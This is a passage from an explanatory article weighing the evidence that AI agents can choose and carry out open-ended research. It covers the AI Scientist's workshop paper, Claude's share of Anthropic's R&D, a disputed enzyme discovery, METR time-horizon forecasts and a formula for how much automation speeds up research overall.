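The gap between 60% and 77% matters a good deal when choosing which ideas to test. If a laboratory has 100 ideas, of which five are good, and can test only ten, picking at random will include 0.5 good ideas on average. If a judge's ratings follow bell curves, one who ranks a good idea above a bad one 60% of the time will include about 0.9, and one who does so 77% of the time about 1.9. Experts also back ideas that fail, so agreeing with them is not quite the same as being right. An agent with unusual but excellent taste would score badly on TASTE, but nobody has shown that the models disagree with experts because they have better taste.

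### What agents have produced, and who directed them

Other evidence is more favourable to agents, though people directed the work to varying degrees. Calling a system "autonomous" does little to clarify how much direction it received. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) applies the term to any system that chooses its own next action within at least one stage of research, so a system can qualify while people choose the question and decide what to publish.

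The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, automates nearly the whole research process, including generating an idea, running the experiments and writing the paper. In 2025, three of its papers went through blind review at a workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand. This happened more than a year before the shadow evaluations, with much weaker models, so it appears to contradict them.

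However, the workshop accepts smaller and more preliminary results than the main conference, and the system had three chances because three papers were submitted. Reviewers also often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Kirgis and colleagues add that a developer can generate many papers cheaply and need not disclose how many failed. Zochi, a system from the company Intology, had a paper accepted for the main proceedings of ACL, a language research conference, but people helped prepare the manuscript, reviewed it internally and helped answer the reviewers.

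Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised that work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Research and development also includes a lot of engineering, which agents do well, so Claude could have led that share without choosing many of the research questions. Even so, the increase is hard to dismiss, because a constant bias in the ratings would not explain it if the rating method stayed the same.

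A discovery in biology looked like stronger evidence. Anthropic said in September that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new system of enzymes resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. By early October, nobody had established what the system does. If the agents had decided for themselves what to look for and recognized that the system was interesting, they would have done some of the work that the other agents struggled with.

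Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputes how much the agents did alone. CNN reported in October that he called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told *The New York Times* that Claude was not trained on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. The finding may well be real and valuable, but without a full record of what people asked the agents to look for, it is weak evidence that agents can choose a direction.

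### The dispute over automated researchers

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with verifiable results and how well it does on open-ended ones. All three also took part in the shadow evaluations. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think changes in people and organizations will set the pace of its effects.

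Others expect the remaining gap to close soon. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects automated AI researchers in 2027. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI already automates a large part of the work. He cites the evaluation group METR, which measures how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. That length rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026.

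The trend is a doubling every four or five months. A three-month project takes a person about 520 hours, which is between five and six doublings beyond 12 hours. At the same pace, models would reach that length in early 2028. A forecaster could predict 2027 by assuming either that the trend speeds up, perhaps because AI helps develop its successors, or that shorter projects are enough.

Kirgis and colleagues would object that such measurements use tasks whose results somebody can score. They accept that agents have beaten experts at improving a fixed measure, but argue that an agent can't choose hypotheses or recognize a dead end in the same way. They also note that Anthropic has cited Claude's rising success in open-ended programming sessions as evidence of progress towards self-improvement. Language models judged those sessions, so the evidence depends partly on the kind of judgement that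 is in doubt.

The forecasters can reasonably reply, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, that AI might speed up its own development without ever doing this kind of open-ended research. If most progress comes from making training more efficient or improving measurable skills, agents that search well when given a score to improve may be enough. People could keep choosing the research directions while agents did everything else.

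How much faster research would go depends on how much of it is left to people. If agents do a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast, and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If agents do half of the work 100 times as fast, research as a whole goes about twice as fast. If they do 90% of it at that speed, it goes about nine times as fast. By the same formula, even if the 26% of work that Claude led at Anthropic had taken no time at all, the work as a whole would have gone only about 35% faster. This estimate leaves out the help Claude gives people with the other 74%. The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same things, whereas a laboratory that can run experiments quickly might try ten ideas instead of carefully choosing one. Good judgement would then matter less, provided the experiments gave clear results.

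Better measurements of that remaining share would help settle the dispute. Epoch AI has made a first attempt by dividing AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories and rating from 0 to 5 how far current systems automate each. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgements, but repeating them would show which kinds of work are changing. However, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) points out that a field can appear to outsiders to progress slowly because people keep their results secret, and considers this plausible for improvements in AI algorithms.

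Published forecasts fall between the two positions. FutureSearch estimates a roughly 30% chance that Google DeepMind will report by the end of 2027 that one of its models has crossed the company's threshold for automating or greatly accelerating AI research. Google DeepMind judges that Gemini 4 Argon has not reached that threshold.
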